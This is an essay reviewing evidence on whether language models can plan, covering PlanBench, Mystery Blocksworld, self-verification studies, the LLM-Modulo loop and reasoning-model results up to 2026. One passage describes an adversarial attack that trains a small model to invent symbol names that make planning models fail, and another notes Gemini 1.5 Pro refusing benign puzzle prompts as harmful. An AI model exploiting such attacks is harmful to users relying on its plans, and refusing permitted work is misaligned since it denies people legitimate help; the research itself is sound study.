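# Can Large Language Models Plan? Kambhampati's Critique and the Later Evidence

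## What planning means here and how PlanBench tests it

In artificial intelligence, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a desired one. Researchers have been writing planning programs for more than half a century. In 2022 Subbarao Kambhampati, a specialist in automated planning at Arizona State University, and his group began testing large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on the same kind of problem. The models did badly, and the group concluded that they could not plan.

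The conclusion matters for whether people can trust AI agents, meaning language models that use tools to edit files, send messages or place orders with little supervision. Longer tasks of this kind involve a plan, and a mistake in the plan is serious when nobody can undo the resulting action. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, argue that a general system that keeps confidently producing wrong plans is unfit for safety-critical work.

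Whether language models can plan also matters for arguments about AI catastrophe. Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) applies only to systems that have "agentic planning", among other properties. Such systems pursue objectives by making plans from a model of the world and carrying them out. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) likewise attributes the danger of extinction to agents capable of long-term planning. If current systems cannot plan, that would be good news, because neither argument would apply to them yet.

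Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made roughly this argument on 19 December 2024. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), he said that there was no evidence of existential risk from current forms of AI, and listed among their limits that they "cannot really reason or plan". He expected later systems to plan but still remain under human control. He did not explicitly link the lack of risk to the inability to plan in the speech, though The Decoder, a news site, reports that he inferred one from the other. In a January 2024 interview with TIME, he had also argued that intelligence brings no desire to dominate. Park (2026), in the Korean report *Yann LeCun: "AI Ruling Humanity Is Science Fiction"*, recounts that by October 2026 he still called an AI takeover science fiction. He described current AI as replaying what humans already know, but now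 made an exception for mathematics and software.

Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a computer scientist, made the link more directly in the University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024). He counted reasoning and planning among the "hazardous abilities" that people feared larger models would acquire, and said his team's experiments showed this fear was unfounded. Iryna Gurevych, who led the study, was more careful, saying the results did not mean that AI was no threat at all.

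How reassuring any of this is depends on what "plan" means. Carlsmith means acting in the open world, where information is incomplete and actions can fail. Kambhampati's group tested something much narrower, with complete information and no surprises. Success at the narrow task would not establish the broader ability. Failure is some evidence against it, but an agent can also do harm by acting on a bad plan.

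A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. It writes one token at a time, choosing each based on all the text so far. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, often after showing it an example, so that later tokens can build on those steps. Researchers also use "planning" to mean choosing a future word before writing the words that lead up to it, which may happen inside the network. That is a separate question, and the tests below don't directly measure it.

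### Classical planning

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) starts from classical planning, the most basic formal version of the task, in which the starting state is fully known and the effect of every action is certain.

A state is a set of facts, such as "block A is on the table"; any fact outside the set is false. An action *a* has three parts: its preconditions pre(*a*), the facts it adds, add(*a*), and the facts it deletes, del(*a*). An agent can carry out *a* in state *s* only if every precondition holds there, that is, if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*. The next state is then

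*s′* = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

Applying an action removes the facts it deletes from the current state, then adds its new facts and leaves everything else unchanged. A problem consists of the available facts and actions, a starting state *I* and a set of goal facts *G*. A sequence of actions is a valid plan if, starting from *I*, each action's preconditions hold when it is applied and the final state contains all of *G*.

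Planning researchers write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Here is the PDDL for putting down a block:

```
(:action put-down
  :parameters (?ob)
  :precondition (holding ?ob)
  :effect (and (clear ?ob) (arm-empty) (on-table ?ob)
               (not (holding ?ob))))
```

The symbol `?ob` stands for any block, and `not` marks a deleted fact. A classical planner, such as the widely used Fast Downward, reads a file like this along with a starting state and a goal, then searches for a plan.

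A valid plan can include unnecessary steps as long as it reaches the goal. An optimal plan is a valid plan with the lowest total cost, which makes it a shortest plan if every action costs the same. A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Soundness alone doesn't make a planner useful, since a program that never returns a plan is still sound. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) illustrate the benefit of soundness in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*. They passed 600 draft plans from InstructGPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to LPG, a sound planner that repairs flaws in a draft. Only 41 of the drafts were valid, but all the plans that LPG returned were.

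### A Blocksworld problem, worked through

Blocksworld is the field's standard toy domain. A hand moves blocks one at a time among stacks on a table. It can pick up a block from the table, unstack a block from another, put a block down, or stack it on another block. The hand can take a block only when the hand is empty and the block is clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. It can stack a block only on a clear block.

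Suppose that C is on A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The starting state is

{C on A, A on table, B on table, C clear, B clear, hand empty}.

The first action is to unstack C from A. Its preconditions are that C is on A, C is clear and the hand is empty, and all three hold. The action deletes those facts and adds "holding C" and "A clear". The plan reaches the goal in six steps. The last column gives the same plan in a second vocabulary, explained below.

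| Step | Blocksworld | State afterwards | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | holding C; A and B clear and on the table | feast C from A |
| 2 | put down C | A, B and C clear and on the table; hand empty | succumb C |
| 3 | pick up B | holding B; A and C clear and on the table | attack B |
| 4 | stack B on C | B on C; A and B clear; A and C on the table; hand empty | overcome B from C |
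| 5 | pick up A | holding A; B on C; B clear; C on the table | attack A |
| 6 | stack A on B | A on B; B on C; A clear; C on the table; hand empty | overcome A from B |

No shorter plan exists, because C has to come off A before A can move, B has to go onto C, A has to go onto B, and each of these three moves takes two actions.

This problem, called the Sussman anomaly, is a classic of the field because the obvious method, achieving one part of the goal and then the other, fails on it. To get A on B first, the hand unstacks C, puts it down, picks up A, and stacks it on B. The hand then cannot pick up B to place it on C, because A is on top of B. It has to take A off again, which undoes the part of the goal already reached. The resulting ten-step plan is valid but not optimal. Starting with B on C is no better, since it puts B on C while C is still on A, leaving A at the bottom of the pile.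 Even with only three blocks, the problem tests planning because a planner has to notice how the steps interfere with one another.

Mystery Blocksworld is the same domain with the words replaced. In the PlanBench prompts "clear" becomes "province", "on the table" becomes "planet", "the hand is empty" becomes "harmony", "holding" becomes "pain" and "on" becomes "craves". The example now begins with

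{C craves A, planet A, planet B, province C, province B, harmony}

and the goal is that A craves B and B craves C. To "attack" an object requires province and planet for that object, and harmony; afterwards pain is true of it and those three facts are false. That is the rule for picking up a block, condition for condition. The other three actions match in the same way, so the six-step plan carries over line by line.

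This kind of renaming is called obfuscation. Fast Downward, a classical planner, performs no worse after it because it doesn't use the meanings of the names. A reader can no longer get hints from knowing about tables and hands, but the prompt still states all the rules needed to solve the problem.

### How PlanBench works

PlanBench turns problems like these into a test of language models. A generator produces random problems, and templates translate each one into English. The prompt lists the possible actions and their restrictions, usually adds one solved problem as an example (a one-shot prompt; a zero-shot prompt has none), and ends with a new problem. A parser converts the model's answer back into formal actions, and a program called VAL checks them. If the parser cannot extract a plan, the answer counts as wrong. Valmeekam and his co-authors wanted to avoid relying on human judgement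 because people tend to give a plausible plan the benefit of the doubt even when it could not be carried out.

The full collection has about 26,250 prompts, covering Blocksworld, a package-delivery domain called Logistics, and obfuscated versions of both. Researchers most often cite a fixed set of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 steps. PlanBench has eight types of test. The scores below are for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in the spring of 2023, on ordinary Blocksworld.

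| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | give any valid plan | 206 of 600 |
| Cost-optimal planning | give a cheapest plan | 198 of 600 |
| Plan verification | say whether a given plan works and, if not, what is wrong | 352 of 600 |
| Plan execution | give the state that a sequence of actions produces | 191 of 600 |
| Replanning | make a new plan after an unexpected change | 289 of 600 |
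| Plan generalization | extend the pattern of an example plan to a new problem | 141 of 500 |
| Plan reuse | solve a problem with the opening part of an example plan | 392 of 600 |
| Goal reformulation | recognize the example's goal in a changed form | 348 to 522 of 600, in three variants |

Only the first two tasks require actual planning. GPT-4 did best at goal reformulation, where repeating the example's plan was enough. Its plan execution score is surprising because that test involves no search. The model is given the actions and only has to apply the update rule to each in turn, yet GPT-4 got fewer than a third right.

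Valmeekam and colleagues also marked GPT-4's failed plans more leniently, to see how close they had come. The most lenient version ignored every action's preconditions and the facts it deletes. A plan then fails only if some goal fact was not true at the start and no action in the plan adds it. Many of GPT-4's plans still failed, which means they left out an action that was plainly needed to reach the goal.

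Valmeekam and colleagues (2023) also ran a small study with people for comparison. Each of the 50 participants received the same description of the rules as the models, a practice problem, and then one problem drawn at random from a set of 500. They wrote a plan in their own words, then rebuilt it by choosing actions from a list so that a program could check it. They received a bonus if the plan was valid. Thirty-nine participants (78%) succeeded, and 35 of their plans were optimal, although they had not been asked for optimal plans. In a separate group of 23 who worked unaided, 17 (74%) produced valid plans.

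The paper calls this baseline preliminary. Fifty people each attempted one problem, so the true success rate could plausibly be from 65% to 87%. They also worked on ordinary Blocksworld, so the result doesn't show how well people would do when the actions have names like "feast" and "succumb".

### Scores before o1

The first models tested scored far below the human figure. GPT-3 produced 6 valid plans out of 600, and BLOOM, an open model of similar size, produced 4 out of 250. Larger models did better over the next two years. Valmeekam and colleagues collected the results in September 2024, just after OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the reasoning models that have since beaten these scores. The counts are valid plans out of 600.

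| Model | Blocksworld, one-shot | Blocksworld, zero-shot | Mystery, one-shot | Mystery, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 206 | 210 | 26 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 170 | 213 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 289 | 356 | 8 | 0 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B (Meta) | 284 | 376 | 21 | 5 |

LLaMA did best of the language models on ordinary Blocksworld, solving 376 of the 600 problems (62.6%), not far below the bottom of the plausible human range. Fast Downward solved all 600, taking about a quarter of a second on each with a personal computer. Including a solved example in the prompt did not reliably help. All four models in the table did better on ordinary Blocksworld without one, and LLaMA solved 92 more problems.

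GPT-4 did best on Mystery Blocksworld, with 26 valid plans (4.3%). Models that did better on ordinary Blocksworld did not reliably do better on this renamed version. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro has no score because it refused the prompts as harmful. When random strings replaced the misleading words, GPT-4 produced 12 valid plans.

To test whether the strange vocabulary was simply confusing the models, the group added a key to the prompt that translated each Mystery term back into its Blocksworld counterpart. Language models are good at translating between equivalent descriptions, and one that could combine the key with its existing Blocksworld ability should have recovered most of the lost accuracy. GPT-4 rose only to 10%, compared with about 35% on the same problems in plain words. Kambhampati took gaps like this as a sign that the models were retrieving plans rather than working them out.

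## Kambhampati's argument that language models retrieve plans, and his LLM-Modulo proposal

Long before chatbots, Kambhampati studied how programs can adapt old plans to new problems. He came to think that language models do something similar, but loosely and without checking the result. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification", but can help a larger system plan by suggesting candidate plans and supplying rough knowledge of the world. It calls what the models do approximate retrieval, which means producing text that resembles stored examples without working out whether it solves the problem. Four premises support the claim that models cannot plan or verify their plans by themselves, and some have held up better than others.

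### Constant time per token

A language model passes each token through the same fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that a system which takes constant time per token cannot do principled reasoning on its own. Their example is the question of whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. A program can eventually confirm every theorem that does follow, but it may run forever on one that doesn't. A model that answers "yes" or "no" in a single token takes no longer on a hard theorem than on an easy one, so it cannot be working out the answer in every case.

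That is right about a single token, but a model can also write out intermediate steps, and it spends more time on harder problems if it writes more steps for them. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that intermediate steps can extend what transformers, the type of network behind these models, are able to compute. Without such steps, a transformer can compute only what a circuit of fixed depth can, and how much the steps add depends on how many it writes. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of such results, a transformer with no limit on its steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing the machine's state and memory into its own text as it goes. In principle, then, a transformer could run Fast Downward. However, as the 2023 paper notes, proving that a transformer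 can use intermediate steps does not prove that training will teach it to.

Kambhampati and colleagues deal with this objection in a footnote. They write that anyone who appeals to chain-of-thought prompts or step-by-step training data is "essentially changing the nature of the original prompt/training", meaning that whoever wrote out the steps supplied the procedure.

This was a fair remark about the prompts of the time. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a solved example that listed the state before and after every action. Its score rose only from 206 to 214 out of 600 on Blocksworld, and from 26 to 54 on Mystery Blocksworld. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024), another study from the group, concludes that such prompts work only when the model can match the example to the new problem in a straightforward way.

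Even with the footnote, the premise does not cover reasoning models, which learn in training to write out their own steps. If step-by-step training counts as outside help, the premise applies only to models that lack it.

### Renamed problems

Kambhampati and colleagues give the drop in accuracy on Mystery Blocksworld as their second reason for thinking that the models are probably retrieving plans. Planning researchers have used this kind of test since 1998, when Drew McDermott introduced renamed domains into their international competition to check that the programs relied only on the formal description. A smaller experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues also suggests retrieval. They took problems that InstructGPT-3 had solved and replaced the example plan in the prompt with a different one, and the model then failed on many of them.

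The drop directly shows that the model relied on the meanings of the words. It could also have been searching for a plan and needed familiar words to keep track of the rules.

People also seem to depend on how a problem is worded. *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) reviews experiments on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Psychologists retold it as a story about monsters who pass globes to one another or change the globes' sizes. The possible states and moves corresponded exactly to those of the original, yet the hardest version took people up to 16 times as long as the easiest. At first they moved slowly, broke rules and got no closer to the goal. They couldn't plan even two moves ahead until they had practised using the rules. The retellings changed more than Mystery Blocksworld does, because they reworded the rules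 as well as the names, and the experiments measured time, whereas PlanBench measures accuracy. Still, wording had a large effect on people who can certainly plan.

In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in logic. They used the Wason task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. People and several models did better when the rule was realistic than when it linked arbitrary features. They cite earlier research in which even academic mathematicians got the arbitrary version right less than half the time.

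The choice of names may also have made Mystery Blocksworld harder than it needed to be. The essay *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* argues that phrases like "pain object" go against ordinary English, and that the version with random strings would be nearly incomprehensible to a person.

Kambhampati's group holds that changing the names in a problem should not affect real reasoning. By that standard people often fail to reason, so the drop alone is weak evidence. The experiment with the translation key is stronger evidence, because GPT-4 was given the ordinary names and still reached only 10%. None of these studies tested people on Mystery Blocksworld, which would be the obvious comparison.

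### Checking their own answers

Kambhampati's group doubted that a model could reach a right answer by criticizing and revising its own attempts. Many researchers had hoped it could, since checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. The group argued that if a model produces its criticisms by retrieval too, it doesn't benefit from how easy the checking would be for an ordinary program.

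Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested this on GPT-4 with 100 problems each from graph colouring, the Game of 24, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Graph colouring means using only a few colours to colour a set of points, some of them joined by lines, so that no two joined points match. To check a colouring, one only has to go through the list of lines.

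GPT-4 proposed an answer, and a separate prompt then asked GPT-4 whether it was correct. If the reply was no, the criticism went into the next prompt along with all the earlier attempts, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, the researchers replaced GPT-4 as the checker with a program that is always right. They also ran a test without feedback, in which GPT-4 answered the same prompt 15 times and the program picked out a correct answer if there was one.

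| Problem | One direct answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program says only "wrong" | Program names the first error | 15 separate tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Self-criticism sharply lowered the graph-colouring score because GPT-4 kept rejecting correct answers. In a separate test it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had already reported this problem in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*. GPT-4 produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 of their 100 sessions, but when checking its answers it never recognized one as correct. In 39 of those sessions it reported clashes that did not exist.

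Stechly and colleagues also conclude that the content of the feedback hardly matters, and that the gains come mostly from having many guesses and a reliable checker. Their graph colouring results support this, but their Blocksworld results don't. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 reached 87% when the feedback named its first error, and 60% when it was told only that it was wrong. Blocksworld is also the one case where GPT-4 improved by checking itself.

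Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) went much further in that direction. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, they had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro check its own plans without an outside program. The prompt told the model to take each action in turn, check its preconditions and write down the resulting state. The model judged each plan five times and went with the majority. Its Blocksworld score rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it reached with a perfect checker. On a version of Mystery Blocksworld, its score rose from 22.3% to 37.8%. When the team removed the instruction to verify each action, nearly all of the gain disappeared.

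Models from 2024 were enough to refute the general claim that language models cannot check plans. A weaker claim survives, that they are not sound verifiers. A sound verifier never accepts a wrong plan, and doing so was Gemini's most common mistake as a checker. Kambhampati and colleagues had themselves noted that a model could in principle learn to verify plans if no guarantee was required.

### Reports of success

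Kambhampati and colleagues divide planning into two parts. The first is knowing which actions exist, what they require and what they do. The second is arranging those actions so that no step interferes with another. They think that models are good at the first part and bad at the second, and that many of the papers that reported successful planning tested only the first.

Their stock example is a wedding plan. A model can list the venue, the caterer and the invitations in a sensible order, but a reader who will never carry out the plan is unlikely to notice if two steps conflict. They also cite a news story about travel guides, mostly generated by language models, that disappointed their buyers.

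Two other cases fit this criticism less well. ReAct and Reflexion, two methods of prompting a model to act step by step, had done well in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores. The simulator decided whether the chore was done, so nobody was mistaking general knowledge for a working plan. Kambhampati and his coauthors object instead that the tasks were too forgiving, because the agent pursued one subgoal at a time or could undo its mistakes. They object to Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a model explores many partial solutions, because people designed the prompts for each problem by hand and any guarantee came from an external check. These are reasonable objections to how much the results prove, but they don't show that anyone mistook general knowledge for a working plan.

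GPT-4's errors also make the division between the two jobs less clear. Valmeekam and colleagues found that about 39% of its plans left out a needed action and so failed even the most lenient marking, which suggests that GPT-4's trouble was not limited to arranging steps.

The other explanation is that a person steers the model to the answer. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to his questioner's body language. Similarly, a user who knows what a good plan looks like, and keeps re-prompting until one appears, may be doing the planning. Kambhampati's group avoids this by having a program send the feedback. That removes unconscious hints, but a program that names the faulty step still helps produce the plan, so the credit belongs to the whole system.

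### The LLM-Modulo loop

LLM-Modulo is the constructive half of the thesis. It takes its name from "SAT modulo theories", a technique in which a general logic solver works together with specialized ones. A language model guesses, and other programs decide whether the guess is good enough:

1. The model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. A reformatter, often a language model as well, converts the plan into whatever form the checking programs need.
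3. A set of critics examines it. Hard critics test correctness, for example whether each action is possible or whether the trip stays within budget. Soft critics judge style and preferences, and a language model may fill this role.
4. A controller pools the criticisms into a new prompt. This may say only "try again", or it may list one error or all of them, or suggest a repair.
5. The model makes another attempt. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts the plan or the allowed number of rounds runs out.

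For PDDL problems, the hard critic is VAL, the plan checker that PlanBench uses. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a later paper from the group, reproduces one of the resulting messages to the model. According to the message, step 4 of the model's plan, stacking b on c, has an unmet precondition because c is not clear.

People do not take part in this inner loop. An expert corrects the description of actions that the critics rely on once per domain, and a user fills in missing requirements once per problem.

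The system outputs only plans that pass the hard critics, so it is sound, but only relative to the description those critics use. If the expert forgets to state that the hand can hold only one block, VAL will accept plans that no real hand could carry out. This risk is practical because Kambhampati and colleagues propose that language models help write these descriptions.

LLM-Modulo's completeness depends on the language model. If the model never proposes a valid plan, the loop reaches its round limit without showing whether the problem was unsolvable or the model's guesses were poor.

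### What the loop achieved

Kambhampati and colleagues report that with VAL's feedback, GPT-4's performance rose to 82% on Blocksworld within 15 rounds and to 70% on Logistics, but reached only about 10% on Mystery Blocksworld. These percentages cover only problems that GPT-4 had already failed. In the original experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 such problems from each domain, and GPT-4 solved 41, 35 and 5 of them with feedback. If those problems were typical of the failures, overall accuracy would be about 88% on Blocksworld, 74% on Logistics and 14% on Mystery Blocksworld. The Blocksworld estimate is close to the 87% in the table above.

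GPT-4's drafts also saved work for LPG, the planner that repairs flawed plans. On Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from a GPT-4 draft, compared with 15.8 when it started from nothing. The drafts saved no steps on Mystery Blocksworld, where the words were unfamiliar.

Travel planning is closer to what people want from an AI agent. A typical request is for a three-day trip for one person from Washington to Myrtle Beach on a $1,400 budget. The position paper reports a sixfold improvement over the baseline after at most ten rounds of feedback. The more detailed *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) gives somewhat different figures. Across 180 requests, GPT-4-Turbo rose from 4.4% to 20.6%, a little under five times the baseline, and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 0% to 5%.

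Their critics were the benchmark's own tests, with the results returned to the model as feedback, so any plan that satisfied all the critics would also pass the benchmark. The score measures how often the model could satisfy them within ten rounds. Even with this feedback, nearly four-fifths of the requests ended without an acceptable plan. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) extended the tests to newer models and three more scheduling tasks. On travel planning, the loop raised GPT-4o's score by about 16 percentage points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 21.

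Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a classical planner may be orders of magnitude more efficient than LLM-Modulo on problems it can solve. But they argue that classical planners accept only problems that someone can state in a restricted formal language, while LLM-Modulo accepts any problem for which there are critics, even if each critic understands only part of the plan. They compare this to NASA mission planning, where different specialists each confirm that they have no objection.

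This is a good answer for travel, where requests arrive in ordinary English and preferences are vague. It doesn't justify using the loop on Blocksworld, which Fast Downward solves perfectly in a fraction of a second. Programming may be the best case for the loop, because no ready-made solver exists for writing software in general, but tests can reject a bad program. Kambhampati and colleagues observe that the field already works this way.

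### Acting and planning

By 2024 many companies were building agents from the same language models that had failed these tests. Kambhampati and colleagues say much of the enthusiasm for these agents comes from confusing acting with planning. Software such as AutoGPT and LangChain lets a model call outside services, so it can book a flight or send an email, but being able to take each action does not ensure that the sequence will reach the goal. They warn that acting without the ability to plan "is surely a recipe for unpleasant consequences".

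In a simulator where mistakes have no lasting consequences, an agent can try actions until something works, and its success will look like planning. An agent that buys a non-refundable ticket before finding out that every hotel is full can't undo the purchase, so the plan has to be checked before the ticket is bought.

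## Reasoning models on planning tasks, from o1 to the models of 2026

OpenAI trained o1-preview by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its written steps ended in a right answer, and released it in September 2024. Kambhampati's group ran it on PlanBench within a week, and Valmeekam and colleagues published the first scores that month. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* followed in October and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them.

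| Test | o1-preview's score |
|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 600 problems | 97.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld, 600 problems | 52.8% |
| The same with random strings as names | 37.3% |
| Larger Blocksworld, 110 problems needing at least 20 steps | 23.6% |
| Sokoban | 12.7% |
| Unsolvable Blocksworld problems recognized, out of 100 | 27% |

o1-preview solved 317 of the 600 Mystery Blocksworld problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 26. The group also tested a version with random strings as names, in case the Mystery vocabulary had appeared in the training data, and o1-preview still solved 224. A model that depended entirely on the meanings of the names would have failed both versions.

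o1-preview did worse when plans were longer. The 110 larger problems had 6 to 20 blocks, and most of the ones it solved needed fewer than 28 steps. It also did badly when no plan existed. The group made 100 problems impossible by adding a contradictory condition to the goal, and o1-preview wrote a full plan anyway for 54 of them. With random names, it recognized only 16% of the impossible problems and wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

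These scores were expensive. A hundred problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $0.65 with GPT-4o. On average, o1-preview took 40 seconds on an ordinary Blocksworld problem and 111 seconds on one with random names, while Fast Downward took a quarter of a second and cost almost nothing. The later journal version, *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam et al., 2025), reports that other methods of using more computation per answer did just as well as o1 at the same price.

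The group also ran o1-preview in a loop with an external verifier, as LLM-Modulo prescribes. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* reports that the model's score rose from 23.6% to 98.2% on the larger Blocksworld problems and from 12.7% to 43.6% on Sokoban. Feedback had barely helped GPT-4 on Mystery Blocksworld, but o1-preview could repair or avoid most of its errors on the larger Blocksworld problems on another attempt, although it could not reliably notice them itself.

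### Against the competition's best planners

PlanBench problems are small. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses a harder test, built on eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest between planning programs. A 2026 revision added newer models.

They generated 45 new tasks in each domain, 360 in all, so that no model could have seen them in training. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than a thousand steps. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it could not write and run a search program. VAL checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each task. They included Scorpion Maidu, which had won the competition's track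 for finding any valid plan.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, and the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, about the same as the 204 solved by LAMA, an older planner that researchers often use for comparison. GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-3.5 solved none.

The team then replaced every name with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped only to 231 solved tasks, GPT-5 dropped to 152, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, dropped from 157 to 93. GPT-4.1 solved none.

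| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, random names | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches for children with allergies) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (planetary vehicles) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
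| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (package delivery) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu, 68% to 65%, depends on the mix of domains. Without Childsnack and Spanner, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 181 tasks solved to 156. Corrêa and colleagues observe that the models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Spanner, for example, every task can be solved by walking down the path, picking up every spanner on the way, and using a different one on each nut.

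The weak domains are weak for different reasons. Miconic is easy in principle, since the elevator can carry its passengers one at a time. But there can be 470 passengers, and one wrong step invalidates the plan, so the main difficulty is probably plan length. Sokoban requires foresight, because a box pushed into a corner cannot be moved out. In Rovers, several vehicles must divide the work of collecting samples, taking pictures and sending back data, and Gemini solved about half as many tasks as Scorpion Maidu.

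A general procedure also explains some of the success in Blocksworld. Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, a well-known method that it may well have learned from its training data. But the model still has to apply the method to a new arrangement of blocks and keep track of each one for hundreds of steps, which takes more than recalling a plan. GPT-4 could not do this with five blocks.

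Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's written steps to check whether it had recognized the domains behind the random names. It regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, and never identified the other four. Renaming lowered its score by seven tasks in each group, whereas the drop should have been much larger in the unrecognized domains if its success depended on recognition. The check isn't conclusive, since a model might recognize a domain without writing that down, but it makes recall an unlikely explanation for most of the result.

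The language models still need far more hardware than the classical planners, which ran on one processor core and typically needed seconds. DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. The study also counted any valid plan as a success, even if a shorter one existed. Classical planners are still better for finding the shortest plan, because some of them search in a way that rules out every shorter one. A language model that writes down a plan gives no such guarantee, and Gemini's habit of unstacking everything will often waste moves.

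### Where reasoning models still fail

Some names are harder for a model to plan with than random strings. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, published in November, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small language model to invent names that make a planning model fail. They rewarded the small model whenever the plan went wrong, and gave it a further reward for choosing words far in meaning from the originals. The main targets were two models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini.

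On Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 solved 89% of problems with the ordinary names, 56% with random English words and 33% with the invented names. For o4-mini the figures were 92%, 44% and 40%. The invented names had a larger effect on an easy task in which an agent fetches a key and opens a door, where DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 83% to 14%. Random words lowered it only to 73%.

Obadinma and Zhu then asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what the names stood for. It recovered most of the meanings, and when they rewrote the problems using its translations, it solved most of them. The model had the information and ability it needed to plan, but often failed when it had to interpret the names and plan at once. An attacker who controls the names in a task could exploit this weakness. The results are weaker evidence of typical performance, because the attack searches for the worst case. They did not test the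 attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose performance dropped so little with random strings.

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2026) tests the separate skills that planning involves. Its 1,040 questions are of eight types, including which actions are possible in a given state, what state follows an action, and whether the agent can ever reach a given state (*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, 2026). With few exceptions, the models tested, including reasoning models, scored below 65%, and they often could not identify the possible actions. A model with this weakness can still produce valid plans of several hundred steps in some domains, because a planner that already has a good method needs only one suitable action at a time.

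The most pessimistic result comes from *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, November 2025), which tested four models on 50 sliding-tile puzzles without tools. In each puzzle, the player slides eight numbered tiles into order on a three-by-three grid with one empty square. GPT-5-Thinking solved 30% at best on a single attempt, and 68% after up to three more attempts with feedback and a hint about the length of the shortest solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle on its first attempt. Invalid moves caused many of the failures.

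In a final experiment, the models only had to choose each move from a list of legal ones, and none of them solved any of the puzzles. Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models cannot plan towards the goal even when they don't have to track the board themselves. But the test was harsher than this conclusion suggests, because each request showed only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, and the run ended as soon as an earlier board recurred. A model could avoid reversing its last move, but it had no record of earlier boards to help it avoid longer loops. It also had to plan afresh at every move. The models' failures when asked for whole solutions are better evidence, though they come from one type of puzzle and from models that are now more than a year old.

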